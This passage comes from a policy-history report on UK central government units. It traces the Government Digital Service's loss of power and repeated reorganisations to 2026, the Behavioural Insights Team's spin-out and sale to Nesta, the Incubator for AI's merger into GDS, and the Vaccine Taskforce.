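The fight resumed in July 2016, when Theresa May became prime minister and reshuffled the government. Anonymous sources told Computer Weekly that senior officials at DWP and HMRC, along with John Manzoni, who ran both the civil service and the Cabinet Office, wanted to return digital work to departments and leave only a small policy team at the centre. Under the reported plans, HMRC might take Verify and DWP might take GOV.UK. The Cabinet Office denied that it planned a break-up, and none followed. People who wanted to protect GDS had an obvious motive for leaking the story, so the reported plans are weaker evidence than later events.

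In August, Bracken's successor, Stephen Foreshew-Cain, left after just under nine months. Kevin Cunnington, from DWP, replaced him. Computer Weekly's *Will Whitehall power struggle cripple Government Digital Service?* reports that insiders saw the appointment as a compromise with the hostile departments. Cunnington promised staff that GDS would stay in one piece. The same article reports Manzoni's reasoning that good people achieve more inside departments than at the centre.

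The government's new description of GDS fitted Manzoni's view. The *Government Transformation Strategy*, published in February 2017, made it GDS's job to "support, enable and assure" digital work, a much weaker role than the absolute control Lane Fox had proposed. A week later, HMRC revealed it was building its own identity system in competition with Verify, according to the BBC's *Whitehall's identity crisis*.

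### Losing policy, then strategy

Data policy moved from GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) on 1 April 2018, under a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2018). DCMS had also fought for digital identity policy, and gained it in June. There was no official announcement of this second transfer, and GDS kept the job of developing Verify (Flood, 2018). Hancock, the culture secretary who gained these functions, had been responsible for GDS three years earlier.

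Soon afterwards, a think tank argued that DCMS should take over the rest of GDS, according to ITPro's *Give DCMS responsibility for GDS, urges think tank*. The government did this eight years later.

The most important division came in 2021, when the Cabinet Office created the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) to lead on strategy and policy. GDS also lost its control over spending that year, but it kept building and running products, such as GOV.UK, for others to use. Margetts had asked in 2016 whether GDS was an army or a band of mercenaries working in other people's departments. After 2021 it was a supplier instead, and CDDO dealt with departments about what they should do.

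### Two moves and a merger

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, Labour announced that GDS, CDDO and i.AI would move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT (Say, *Government digital functions move to DSIT*). Ministers wanted digital policy and delivery in one place. Outside experts interviewed in *'On reflection I feel more optimistic'* (Trendall, 2024) saw the attraction but doubted that a new department could give orders to older and larger ones. Gavin Freeguard, an associate at the Institute for Government, thought much depended on the ministers involved getting on, and asked what would happen after a reshuffle.

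In January 2025 the government merged GDS with CDDO, i.AI and the Geospatial Commission under the name Government Digital Service. It also gave the new GDS back the spending controls that the old one had held from 2011 to 2021. Trendall (2025) asked the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, how the new GDS could push reforms through from outside the Cabinet Office. Kyle pointed to a group of three senior ministers: himself, Pat McFadden for the centre of government and Darren Jones for the Treasury. This was weaker backing than Maude had given GDS, because it depended on three people keeping their jobs. By 2026 Jones had left the Treasury for a post under the prime minister.

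GDS also gained responsibility for public sector cyber security in June 2025, when Starmer moved it to DSIT so that GDS's experts could work on it (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). But GDS was losing senior leaders. The merger plan had included a permanent chief digital officer to run GDS. Joanna Davinson, who held the post temporarily, left in September 2025, and the government decided against replacing her. *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (Markson, 2026) reports that DSIT's permanent secretary took over as head of the digital profession across government. David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, left in December 2025, according to LBC's *DWP cyber incident 'probably an attack', former UK technology chief says*.

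In July 2026 another new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. According to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, GDS goes to an enlarged DCMS and AISI to the Cabinet Office. This moves AISI to the centre of government and GDS further from it. CNews' *Британскую госслужбу цифровых услуг отфутболивают в третье по счету ведомство* (2026) reports that Laura Gilbert, a former director of data science at Downing Street, was surprised, given how much of the government's agenda depends on digital services. She also warned that the best technical staff find other jobs quickly when a reorganisation goes unexplained.

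### Where GDS stood in late 2026

GDS had no single head. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a September chart, shows two directors general under the permanent secretary. Christine Bellamy ran digital products, including GOV.UK and One Login, the government's sign-in system. Emily Middleton ran digital transformation, which covered strategy, the CustomerFirst pilot and the government's chief technology, data and AI officers. Both appointments had been interim, but by mid-October Middleton's official profile, *Emily Middleton* (2024), no longer described her as interim. The Government Cyber Unit was in a different part of DCMS, despite Starmer's plan to bring cyber security into GDS.

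Some responsibilities now overlap, because the Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption across the civil service while Middleton's remit includes AI adoption across the public sector. Susannah Storey, the permanent secretary, defended the reorganisation to a parliamentary committee in October as "digital mainstreaming", according to Biometric Update's *UK publishes draft data-sharing code for digital verification services*.

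GDS works with councils through a team called GDS Local. *Digital devolution* (Swan and Ball, 2026) describes the team's programme with the local government ministry. In December DCMS announced a plan for departments to buy cloud computing together (*Launch of new National Cloud Infrastructure Programme*). Departments spend about £1 billion a year on cloud computing, mostly through separate purchases, so the centre still has an obvious job. GDS therefore looks well established as an operator of services, but its authority over departments is much less certain and has probably declined again since the merger.

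### Who wrote the history

GDS's founders have supplied much of its published history. Bracken went on to co-run Public Digital, a consultancy that employs other GDS veterans. Middleton was a partner there before she joined GDS. The firm reposted The Economist's article, which relies heavily on Bracken and Maude. In *Whitehall's revenge*, Leach (2016) remembers a call from someone at GDS who was writing the unit's "autobiography" when it was four years old. He says civil servants saw that as overconfident.

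Universal Credit, the main benefit for people out of work, had a disastrous first IT system, and sources differ on GDS's role in replacing it. The Economist writes that a team led by GDS coders rebuilt the system. Margetts, writing while the work was going on, says that the Department for Work and Pensions was building the new system with advice from GDS.

Academic work is only a partial check. Kattel's account draws on interviews with GDS's leaders and other insiders, which he acknowledges give mostly an internal view, and he thanks Bracken for his help. The Institute for Government is more detached from GDS. Its 2016 report on digital government attributed the problem largely to the departments, whose leaders needed to understand digital change much better. A stronger central unit would not have fixed that by itself. Dunlop calls the 2026 break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing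 focus, expertise and coordination*, but she also notes that GDS had struggled to transform services from inside the Cabinet Office.

### Why did it decline?

Maude and his allies attribute GDS's decline mainly to the loss of a sponsor. Maude told The Economist that GDS had been "hollowed out" since 2015, and Bracken's resignation about three months after Maude left is consistent with that explanation. Yet the budget went up that autumn, and GDS kept its spending controls for another six years. Maude's departure seems to have left GDS unable to enforce its powers long before it formally lost them.

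Later support from a minister and an adviser did not restore that ability. Computer Weekly's sources described Ben Gummer, who became Cabinet Office minister in 2016, as an admirer of GDS, but its chief had gone within weeks of his appointment. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, backed central control of government data in 2020, but GDS lost its strategy role the next year. Maude, by contrast, had spent five years overruling departments on GDS's behalf.

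Departments' resistance helps to explain why GDS needed that protection. Bracken blames a "culture of sovereignty", and says the turn to shared platforms made it worse because departmental leaders thought platforms took away their power. Many departments had already resented losing their websites. As Bracken's explanation would predict, resistance was fiercest at HMRC and DWP, which had large IT operations of their own. HMRC built rivals to GDS's products, whereas Margetts expected smaller agencies to struggle without GDS's help. Collins (2016) also quotes Maude complaining of officials who sabotaged shared services after ministers had collectively agreed to them.

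The two accounts explain more together than separately. Those who resisted GDS had tried for years to weaken it, and they succeeded in 2015 because Maude had left.

Weak delivery is a less flattering explanation, and the founders concede part of it. Maude has said that GDS would have been safer in 2016 if it had replaced more of the old systems and done so more quickly. According to ITPro's *Government-as-a-platform is 'dead' declares former GDS head Francis Maude*, the programme identified 24 common functions that departments could share, but work had begun on only five when Maude declared it dead. Take-up of Verify was already slow in 2015.

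The best evidence for weak delivery as the explanation comes from 2018. Computer Weekly's *GDS needs to prove it can still transform government* points out that after 12 months the Cabinet Office had still not recruited the chief data officer it had promised, and by then DCMS had lost patience and taken over data policy. Weak delivery is a less convincing explanation for 2015, when HMRC and DWP opted out of a platform programme that had barely started. It is also hard to separate from resistance by departments, because a shared platform that large departments refuse to use will look like a failure however good the software is. Notify, which lets public bodies send texts, emails and letters, did find users, and had sent 1.88 billion messages by October 2020.

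The last explanation is that GDS made itself less necessary. Rainer Kattel and Ville Takala argue in *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector* (2021) that GDS succeeded by introducing new ways of working, then spread those skills so well that they became ordinary civil service practice. In their view, this undermined GDS's own "dynamic capabilities", roughly its ability to question and change how things are done.

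There is good evidence that the skills spread. The Cabinet Office told Parliament that the GDS Academy had trained more than 10,000 civil servants. *Organising for digital delivery*, a review on the government's website, found that HMRC, DWP, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence had hired experienced digital leaders. The spread of skills could explain a slow loss of purpose at GDS between about 2017 and 2021, but not the fights of 2015 and 2016, when departments were trying to escape GDS's control and, according to Margetts, some seemed to be purging the digital chiefs it had put in place.

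Departments still needed central direction after 2017, even though success had made GDS less distinctive. The same review attributed much of the estimated financial benefit from digital work to spending controls. Ministers evidently agreed, since they returned those controls to GDS in 2025. Kattel and Takala's claim is about GDS's own capacity for change, not about whether departments needed central direction.

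None of the four explains the moves of 2024 and 2026 very well. Both times, a new prime minister reorganised the departments and GDS went where its functions seemed to fit. Gilbert said that, as far as she knew, nobody had consulted the teams' leaders before the first move.

AISI is less exposed to the resistance that hurt GDS, because it tests companies' models and does not take systems or budgets away from departments. The argument about success applies more directly to AISI, because if AI companies and regulators learned to do its tests as well as it does, it would have to keep inventing new ones to stay useful. Its move to the Cabinet Office is probably good for it, but GDS had its worst defeats during its 13 years there.

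### Why the name survived

GDS runs services that people use every day, including GOV.UK and Notify, and these needed a team to maintain them whoever was in charge of digital policy. Each reorganisation could therefore move data policy, identity policy or spending controls elsewhere and leave the product teams largely alone. CDDO, which took the strategy work, kept its separate name for only four years.

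The GDS name was also worth keeping. Other countries copied GDS, and in November 2015 President Obama wrote to thank Bracken for his help with the American version. At home it attracted specialists who would not have applied for an ordinary government job. Leach remembers the pitch as "you're not joining the civil service, you're joining GDS". There was speculation about a new brand before the 2025 merger, but ministers kept the existing one, which Trendall calls the most recognisable in Whitehall. Keeping the name cost nothing and suggested continuity with a period people remembered fondly.

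On paper, the merged unit was more like the GDS of 2011 than the GDS of 2022 had been, because it again combined strategy, products and spending controls. But it lacked the position Lane Fox had wanted for GDS, under a chief executive with a direct line to the cabinet secretary.

A survival study would record all this as one unit that has existed continuously for 15 years. Libgober's method, which tracks people, would show a sharp break in 2015 and 2016, when most of the founding leaders left.

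## Case history: the Behavioural Insights Team

BIT spent three and a half years in government and has spent more than twelve outside it. Francis Maude, the minister who protected GDS, also arranged BIT's departure. BIT was already a company when Maude left office in 2015. By 2021 it had about 15 times as many staff as when it left the Cabinet Office.

### A team on probation

David Halpern, who had worked in Downing Street under Tony Blair, started the team in July 2010 with a staff of seven and a small office in Admiralty Arch, according to Prospect's *Inside the nudge unit*. The team drew on *Nudge* (2008), a book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein about how governments can influence people's choices without forbidding anything. David Cameron, the new prime minister, had read the book, and Thaler worked with the team from the beginning.

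Behavioural economists pay close attention to defaults, meaning what happens if a person does nothing. For example, more people save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out. Ordinary government units stay open by default. The government changed that default for BIT by giving it a two-year "sunset clause", under which the team would close unless the government actively chose in the summer of 2012 to keep it.

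The Behavioural Insights Team's *Annual update 2011-2012* (2012) lists the objectives BIT had to meet by 2012: transform two major areas of policy, spread understanding of behavioural insights across government and achieve at least a ten-fold return on its cost. Unlike the agencies in Carpenter and Lewis's learning model, BIT knew from the start when politicians would judge it and by what measures.

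Halpern announced in a 2012 Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) blog post that the prime minister and the cabinet secretary had decided to keep the team and expand its work. According to the annual update, the review found that the team had met all three objectives. Nesta, the innovation charity that now owns BIT, later gave a more modest account, conceding that the team "hadn't completely transformed whole policy areas".

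Estimates of the return also differ. Halpern expected savings and gains of around £300 million by the end of the Parliament. The Centre for Public Impact describes the return as thirty-fold, while Nesta puts it at more than a hundred-fold. These two figures are too far apart for either to serve as a measurement. BIT may well still have passed the ten-fold test, because even a tiny improvement in tax collection would repay the cost of such a small team many times over.

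### Why it started with letters

The deadline and the financial target probably strongly influenced what BIT worked on. A school reform might take a decade to show results, and nobody could then say how much of the improvement was due to a team of seven. A new reminder letter about unpaid tax can show a result in weeks. HMRC was sending reminders anyway, so new wording cost almost nothing, and BIT could compare any extra payments directly with its own cost.

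BIT tested changes like this with randomised controlled trials. It randomly assigned people to get the new letter or the old one, then compared what they did. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other way, so a large enough difference in payment must come from the wording. Halpern wrote in 2012 that these trials' results had done more than anything else to change minds in Whitehall.

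Trials could also start very small. BIT and the Department for Work and Pensions tried a new way of talking to jobseekers in one jobcentre in Loughton, Essex, then across the county, and then nationally, as Halpern recounts in *Finding the 'unicorns'* (2019).

This way of working avoided most of the fights that GDS had. HMRC kept its letters and its data, and could take the credit for any extra tax it collected. In 2012 Halpern said that HMRC had perhaps made the best use of behavioural methods of any department. A few years later HMRC was among GDS's fiercest opponents, so it evidently objected to losing control rather than to help from the centre in general.

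The approach suited some problems much better than others. Ravi Gurumurthy, the chief executive of Nesta, wrote in 2021 that behaviours such as violence and obesity do not come from inertia or small frictions, and can require a much broader set of tools. The team had two years to prove itself, so it had good reason to leave such problems until later.

### The search for a partner

BIT had customers outside Whitehall before it became a company. According to John's lecture slides, *Entrepreneurialism in British government*, one of its staff was on secondment to the government of New South Wales in 2012–13. After the 2012 review, the British government allowed the team to charge other governments and organisations for work with a clear social purpose.

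On 1 May 2013 the Cabinet Office opened a competition to find a commercial partner for BIT. Its press release, *Government launches competition to find a commercial partner for the Behavioural Insights Team*, described BIT as the first policy unit to spin off from central government and called the process "employee-led".

The Independent's *The great Civil Service sell-off* reports that a partner could bid for up to half of the business, staff would own at least a quarter, and the government would guarantee contracts for several years. Maude called this kind of company a mutual. The only part of central government that had already become one was MyCSP, the civil service pensions administrator, in 2012. Ministers hoped for dozens more, and as many as 75,000 civil servants, one in six, might eventually move to mutuals.

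Some evidence suggests that BIT wanted to leave government. Chambers (2013), in the Civil Service World editorial *Mutuals are best when nudged*, reports that Halpern, BIT's founder, "only ever wanted his unit to have a limited lifespan within government". His staff may have been less keen.

### The 2014 deal

Nesta, which had itself been a public body until shortly before, won the competition. The Cabinet Office's *‘Nudge Unit’ forming mutual joint venture* (2014) announced the deal on 5 February, with Halpern as chief executive and his deputy, Owain Service, as managing director.

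The new company, Behavioural Insights Limited, would do about as much work for the Cabinet Office as before. In a blog post announcing the change, BIT called the Cabinet Office its "first and principal client". A framework agreement allowed any British public body to commission the company directly. It could also work for charities and foreign governments, and for businesses if the project had a social purpose.

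The government and Nesta each held 30% of the company, and staff and other individuals held the remaining 40%. Daily Research News' *Government's Nudge Unit Spun-Off as Separate Mutual Firm* (2014) gave the government's stake as 30%, but also described the company as split into thirds between Nesta, the staff and the government.

Nesta contributed £1.9 million in financing and services, according to The Independent's *Whitehall sells pioneering ‘Nudge Unit’ for £2m*. If all of that paid for a 30% stake, the company was worth about £6.3 million. This estimate is probably too high, because part of the contribution was in services and the newspaper questioned how much money would change hands.

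The government kept some influence through the board. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Behavioural Insights Team* lists one representative each from the Cabinet Office and Nesta, alongside Halpern, Service and the chair, Peter Holmes. Gus O'Donnell, a former cabinet secretary, chaired the company's panel of academic advisers.

### From 16 staff to 250

The Cabinet Office funded the team before 2014, so there is no earlier company turnover to compare with the later figures, but staff numbers go back further. The 2013 staff figure comes from the main civil service union, as quoted in HuffPost UK's *Whitehall Nudge Unit, Which Devised 'Fake' Jobseeker' Test, To Be Part-Privatised*. The last two rows show average headcount and income from Nesta's *Annual report and accounts* (2025).

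| Date | Staff | Annual income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 | – | Prospect |
| May 2013 | about 12 | – | HuffPost UK |
| February 2014 | 16 | – | Daily Research News |
| 2015 | more than 60 | – | Prospect |
| 2021 | more than 250 | more than £20m | Nesta |
| Year to March 2024 | 242 | £22.3m | Nesta |
| Year to March 2025 | 220 | £24.9m | Nesta |

By 2021 BIT had run more than 700 randomised trials and worked with governments in more than 50 countries. By then it also owned businesses in the United States, Australia, Singapore, Canada and France.

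GDS grew even faster than BIT while inside government, so the spin-out may not explain all of BIT's growth. But GDS depended on money from the Treasury to grow, while BIT depended increasingly on money from clients, so BIT could survive the departures of Maude in 2015 and Cameron in 2016. Halpern also stayed at BIT for 14 years, whereas Bracken left GDS after four.

### The sale to Nesta

In 2021 Nesta bought the 70% of the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) that it did not already own for £15.4 million, which valued the whole company at £22 million. According to BIT, the Cabinet Office received £6.6 million for its 30%, an employee benefits trust received £6.05 million for its 27.5%, and individual shareholders received £2.75 million for their 12.5%.

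Nesta wanted BIT's expertise for its own goals, which included halving obesity and cutting carbon emissions from homes. Gurumurthy added that Nesta's endowment could pay for exploratory research that no client would commission, and that BIT's consultancy work would bring in revenue. He said the two would remain distinct organisations.

The sale ended both government and employee ownership, so BIT was a mutual for less than eight years. Its separation from the state is still not quite complete, because the Office for National Statistics counts the Nesta Trust, which holds Nesta's endowment, as part of the public sector.

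### BIT in 2025 and 2026

BIT struggled after the sale. In the year to March 2024 Nesta cut its valuation of the company by £4.4 million and blamed staff turnover and the economic climate, among other things. It raised the valuation by £0.8 million the following year, when BIT won new contracts, and described the company as "in a much more robust position". These are Nesta's internal valuations, based on the cash it expects BIT to generate.

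The income figures support a cautious version of that claim. In the later year, BIT's income was 11% higher than in 2021 and its headcount was 9% lower. Income per full-time member of staff therefore rose from about £101,000 to £124,000. Inflation accounts for some of the increase in income.

Halpern stepped down in 2024 (Sanders, 2024, *The end of an area for evidence-based government*). BIT also dropped its full name. Nesta's *Four big shifts* explains that "BIT" suited a broader offer that included design and artificial intelligence as well as behavioural science, and mentions Halpern's suggestion that the letters might stand for "Behaviour, Innovation and Testing".

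Other firms now sell similar services. In May 2026 BIT's former head of evaluation, Giulia Tagliaferri, became head of behavioural science at the British public affairs arm of the research company Ipsos (Daily Research News, *Former Nesta Leader Joins Ipsos UK Public Affairs*, 2026). Her departure shows that BIT has to compete for specialists as well as clients, though one departure is poor evidence of decline.

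### The case for leaving

Maude's main argument was that BIT could grow more as a company. Hardman's *Ministers nudge policy unit into private sector* quotes a source close to Maude who wanted to "make public assets pay their way". Demand for BIT's help was rising at home and abroad, and a small Cabinet Office team could not meet much of it. British taxpayers would reasonably have questioned paying for more staff to advise Australian states or foreign tax authorities. A company could charge those clients enough to hire the extra people.

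Leaving also freed BIT from civil service pay limits and let staff own part of the organisation. The employee trust and the individual shareholders together received £8.8 million in 2021.

The framework agreement also helped local clients, because councils and other public bodies could commission BIT directly without first persuading the Cabinet Office that their problem deserved a central team's attention.

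### The case against

The Independent noted in its headline that Whitehall had sold the unit and "will now pay for its services". The state had recruited the team, taught it how government works and provided the departments where it built its reputation. After February 2014, the state had to pay a company for the same people's time.

It is hard to say whether taxpayers lost by this. The Cabinet Office received £6.6 million for its shares, but a full account would also have to include the fees that departments paid BIT between 2014 and 2021 and the cost of doing the same work in-house. Much of BIT's value was in its staff, who could have resigned and set up their own consultancy, in which case the government would have received nothing.

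Disclosure of the terms was a clearer failure. The Cabinet Office at first refused to reveal what Nesta had paid, citing commercial confidentiality. It gave way after the National Audit Office, which expects ministers to publish details of such sales, raised concerns.

Unions objected to the whole programme of mutuals. Dave Prentis of Unison called it "privatisation by stealth" and feared for pensions and conditions. Mark Serwotka of the Public and Commercial Services Union saw "nothing mutual, co-operative or employee-led" in the plans, and his union cited a survey in which only 16% of civil servants were interested in exploring the idea. The unions had some grounds for objecting, because ministers had imposed the change at MyCSP during strikes by staff who wanted to remain civil servants. But the survey covered civil servants in general and shows little about what BIT's staff wanted. The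 fear that big outsourcing companies would take over proved wrong for BIT, whose buyer was a charity.

Ekklesia's *Civil service privatisation damages democracy* raised the question of public accountability. This objection is weaker against BIT than it would be against a body with powers of its own, because BIT gives advice and the department that acts on it still answers to Parliament.

Losing its closeness to ministers may have harmed BIT most, though the effect is difficult to measure. The Centre for Public Impact's *BITs and pieces* attributes part of BIT's success to its members' networks in Whitehall and their understanding of how policy gets made. Staff could take both with them in 2014, but contacts go out of date as officials change jobs, and new recruits to a company do not acquire them in the same way.

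BIT became less of a British government adviser as it grew, but it kept some access. During the deadlock over Brexit, Halpern described in The Independent's *Even after the Brexit earthquake, there is still life in the government’s Nudge Unit* how departments came to BIT for ideas that did not need Parliament's attention. Nesta's *Annual report and accounts* (2023) describes a Rapid Insights Team that Nesta and BIT set up to give policymakers timely advice. By 2025, though, most of the BIT projects that Nesta highlighted were abroad, including malaria nets in Nigeria and Uganda and work for the government of Abu Dhabi.

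### The teams that grew up in departments

The government kept some behavioural expertise when BIT left, because departments had begun to build their own. BIT had given more than 100 seminars to civil servants by 2012. Halpern said that, besides HMRC, the energy, health and business departments and the courts service had embraced the approach. Chambers reported in May 2013 that departments were already developing in-house nudge teams, and expected that they would therefore not need to buy in consultants.

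Halpern wrote in 2019 of "a flourishing of in-house behavioural insights teams" in Whitehall and other public bodies. He gave no count, so it is hard to know how many were substantial teams rather than one or two analysts. Support for trials in general also grew. The Civil Service Blog's *Behavioural insights give policy a nudge* (2015) mentions seven What Works Centres, which collect evidence about which policies work, in fields from crime to wellbeing. Whitehall also had an advisory panel to help officials design trials.

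Kattel and Takala argued that GDS undermined itself by making its skills commonplace. The same process was less dangerous for BIT because, as departments learned to run simple trials themselves, it could look for clients in places where the methods were still new. The in-house teams also made the spin-out less risky for the government, which would otherwise have depended on a single supplier of behavioural expertise.

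### What made the spin-out possible

BIT had a product that buyers could understand. A trial of a new letter, for example, has a beginning, an end, a price and a result. The sunset clause probably helped, because it had pushed BIT to build the kind of record a consultancy would want to show its clients. A unit that mainly gives confidential advice to a minister would struggle to describe its past work to anyone else.

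The team's work also had many possible buyers, since every country collects taxes and most have patients who miss appointments and students who skip classes. If the Cabinet Office had been its only client, the company would have depended on ministers as much as before, and one cancelled contract could have closed it.

BIT also needed very little secret information and no state authority. The client supplied the data, sent the letters and decided whether to adopt the new version. GDS could not have left government and kept its powers. Departments would hardly have accepted a private company's veto over their IT spending, and its rivals for government contracts would have had good reason to sue. Chambers also thought that many of GDS's staff wanted to work in public service and might have left for larger IT firms if GDS had become a company. If AISI left government, its biggest problems would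 be secrecy and authority, because some of its work depends on access that companies give to a government and might refuse to a consultancy.

BIT had help that other units could not count on. Its founder wanted to leave, Maude wanted an example for his mutuals programme, and the Cabinet Office agreed to be the first client. Nesta was willing to invest in a company with a social purpose and later to buy the rest of it. Without the Cabinet Office contract, the team of 16 would still have had a service to sell, but it would have had to find all its income on the open market from the first day.

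## Case histories: the Incubator for AI and three other central units

i.AI was a separate unit for about 14 months before ministers merged it into GDS, whereas BIT had three and a half years inside government to build a service it could sell. i.AI is probably the closest comparison for AISI, because both date from 2023 and hire AI specialists on fixed terms, though AISI still has a separate identity.

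The Vaccine Taskforce, the health technology unit NHSX and the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit also help to show whether GDS and BIT were typical.

### How i.AI began

Before the Incubator for AI, the Cabinet Office already had an Incubator for Automation and Innovation, also known as i.AI, which dated from 2022. According to its page *About us*, this software team built quick prototypes, including a tool that let the public check their eligibility for a government scheme. It is unclear whether the later unit grew out of this team or only inherited its abbreviation.

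Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, sponsored the Incubator for AI (i.AI). ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* reports that he told a government training conference that AI could make the civil service far more productive by taking over routine tasks. The government announced the unit in November 2023, according to *Lead Applied AI Engineer (i.AI)*, a 2024 job advert from Government Digital & Data.

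i.AI also had a direct connection to Downing Street. It started with 30 technical experts under Laura Gilbert, who ran data science at No. 10, as its head of strategy recalled (Bew (2024), in *Welcome to the i.AI*). Its first open-source project, Redbox, came from an event that Gilbert's data scientists hosted, where a civil servant suggested the idea. Redbox used AI to summarise policy documents and help officials prepare briefings.

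In February 2024 Dowden announced 40 more staff for the Incubator for AI (i.AI), which had 10 pilot projects at the time. Imperial College London's *Deputy Prime Minister sets out government plans for AI at Imperial* reports that he also planned to spend £110 million on AI in public services.

The same package gave i.AI some influence over departments. techUK's *UK Government doubles down efforts to deploy AI across the public sector* (2024) describes an agreement with the Treasury under which departments would have to work with i.AI when they introduced AI projects. This was much weaker than GDS's early power over IT spending, because departments did not need i.AI's approval and could presumably consult it and then do what they had already planned. techUK, which represents technology companies, also asked how the government would judge whether the money had been well spent.

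### Who worked there

i.AI hired most of its staff from outside the civil service, and many of its contracts were short. In May 2024 it advertised for a deputy director on a salary of £75,000 to £117,800. The appointment was for 20 months, according to Government Digital & Data's *Deputy Director, i.AI Strategy and Business Engagement* (2024). Two years later, i.AI was offering a recruiter 24 months (Incubator for AI's *Senior Talent Partner, i.AI*).

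Former members of the Incubator for AI have gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and to the NHS and the Ministry of Justice. Its *About us* page presents these moves as a reason to join. The public sector keeps much less of the benefit when an engineer moves to an AI company than when one moves to the NHS.

Shahrukh Wani, who helped to write a guide to i.AI's methods for other governments, defends the pay as good value in *How to build an AI team in government* (2026). Wani adds pension contributions and an assumed 20% for overheads to an engineer's salary of £105,000 to £115,000, which brings the total to about £163,000 to £178,000 a year. A consultant from one of the four largest accountancy firms would cost £198,000 to £308,000 for 220 days' work. The comparison assumes that the government needs the consultant for the whole year, and a consultant would be cheaper for a six-week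 project. But a unit like i.AI is supposed to meet a permanent need for AI skills, and its engineers can use what they learn on one project in the next.

### Two reorganisations in six months

i.AI lost its sponsor at the July 2024 election, eight months after its launch was announced. Within days it was on its way to DSIT with GDS and CDDO. Peter Kyle told a parliamentary committee that public services had fallen behind after years of too little investment and reform, according to UK Parliament's transcript. His argument was about digital government as a whole. i.AI seems to have moved because it was in the same category as GDS, and not because of anything it had done.

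The Incubator for AI's administrative transfer to DSIT continued after the announcement. According to its job advert *Head of Operations (i.AI)*, the Cabinet Office would employ the successful applicant at first, with a transfer to DSIT to follow, probably in April 2025.

By then i.AI was no longer a separate unit. The official notice, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, states that i.AI "became part of Government Digital Service" in January 2025. According to Kyle's statement to Parliament, part of the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team that worked on the ethical use of technology, joined at the same time (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

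### What survived the merger

i.AI kept its name, its website and its own recruitment team. In July 2026 it had about 60 staff, twice as many as at the start, but fewer than the 70 that Dowden's expansion would have produced.

i.AI lost its separate status and its own reporting line to the top. One of its deputy directors now reports to the government's chief AI officer, according to Incubator for AI's *Deputy Director Portfolio and Impact*. The chief AI officer also chairs quarterly reviews of i.AI's projects, which determine where its resources go. The advert that describes these reviews, Incubator for AI's *G7- Senior Strategy Manager*, still calls i.AI an "autonomous technical unit". Its engineers may work autonomously, but the chief AI officer, who is outside the team, now has a large say in what they work on.

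i.AI was not even the only AI team in the merged GDS. In August 2025 GDS described a new Public Sector AI Adoption Unit, which would help departments to scale up AI projects. Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars Programme* (2025) lists i.AI's skill at building prototypes as one of the things GDS could offer. i.AI had built 22 by then.

Downing Street remained interested in i.AI. The unit delivers the "Big Bets Programme", a set of AI products for the public that the prime minister sponsors and that should show results within six months. For this programme i.AI reported to both DSIT and No. 10, according to the No10 AI Unit's *Public Sector AI Lead*. i.AI had therefore found a new sponsor after Dowden, but only for this programme and not for the unit's independence.

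i.AI's products came through the merger better than its independence did, but some did not last much longer. By May 2026 ministers had closed Redbox and three other AI pilots: Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates, Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard, a tool for pharmacists. The minister responsible, Ian Murray, said that widely available products had overtaken several of them. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that work continued on Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to consultations.

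These closures suggest that i.AI's products protect it less than GOV.UK protects GDS. Nobody sells a ready-made replacement for the government's website, but general AI assistants can summarise documents about as well as a small public team's software, and they improve without government effort. The closures do not prove that the pilots failed, since a tool can be useful for two years and then become unnecessary.

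i.AI fits the definition of absorption only partly. Its functions and staff passed into GDS, but people inside and outside government still recognise it. By Lewis's narrow definition of an agency's death, i.AI probably survived, but by Greasley and Hanretty's broad one it ended in January 2025.

AISI was in the same department that month, and Kyle left it separate. The most likely reason is that i.AI and GDS both built digital tools for public services, while no other team in the department tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If so, a second government body doing similar work would threaten AISI more than a change of department would. But this inference rests on one pair of units, and ministers may simply have cared more about AISI.

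### Where i.AI has been since July 2026

Andy Burnham's reorganisation could have split i.AI from GDS, because GDS went to DCMS but responsibility for AI adoption in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention i.AI.

i.AI almost certainly went to DCMS. Dunlop describes it as part of GDS in her criticism of the reorganisation. An advert with a September 2026 deadline also places the team "within the Government Digital Service" (Incubator for AI's *Strategy Officer (HEO)*). The chief AI officer, who oversees i.AI's work, was also in DCMS that month, according to the department's organisation chart.

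This separates i.AI from the ministers responsible for AI adoption. Dunlop points out that the AI minister's responsibilities are split between two departments, neither of which contains GDS. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ollie Ilott leads the new AI Taskforce, which is also in the prime minister's office. i.AI could lose influence without anyone deciding that it should, because ministers at the centre have other AI teams closer to them.

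### The Vaccine Taskforce

Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, proposed the Vaccine Taskforce, and the government announced it in April 2020. Boris Johnson was its main sponsor. In May he appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who specialised in medicines, as its chair, and she reported directly to him.

The Vaccine Taskforce had to secure vaccines before anyone knew which would work, so it bought several types at once and accepted that some of the money would be wasted. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence attribute the Vaccine Taskforce's success to measurable aims, wide powers and a high tolerance of risk. It had a budget that other parts of government could not take, and it could get ministers' approval quickly.

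This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an argument for giving the 2026 AI Taskforce similar powers. Coleman and Lawrence also count the number of doses delivered among the Vaccine Taskforce's aims, although the NHS did most of the delivery. A pandemic also removes much of the usual opposition, and permanent secretaries who had fought GDS for years over websites had little reason to resist a unit that was buying vaccines.

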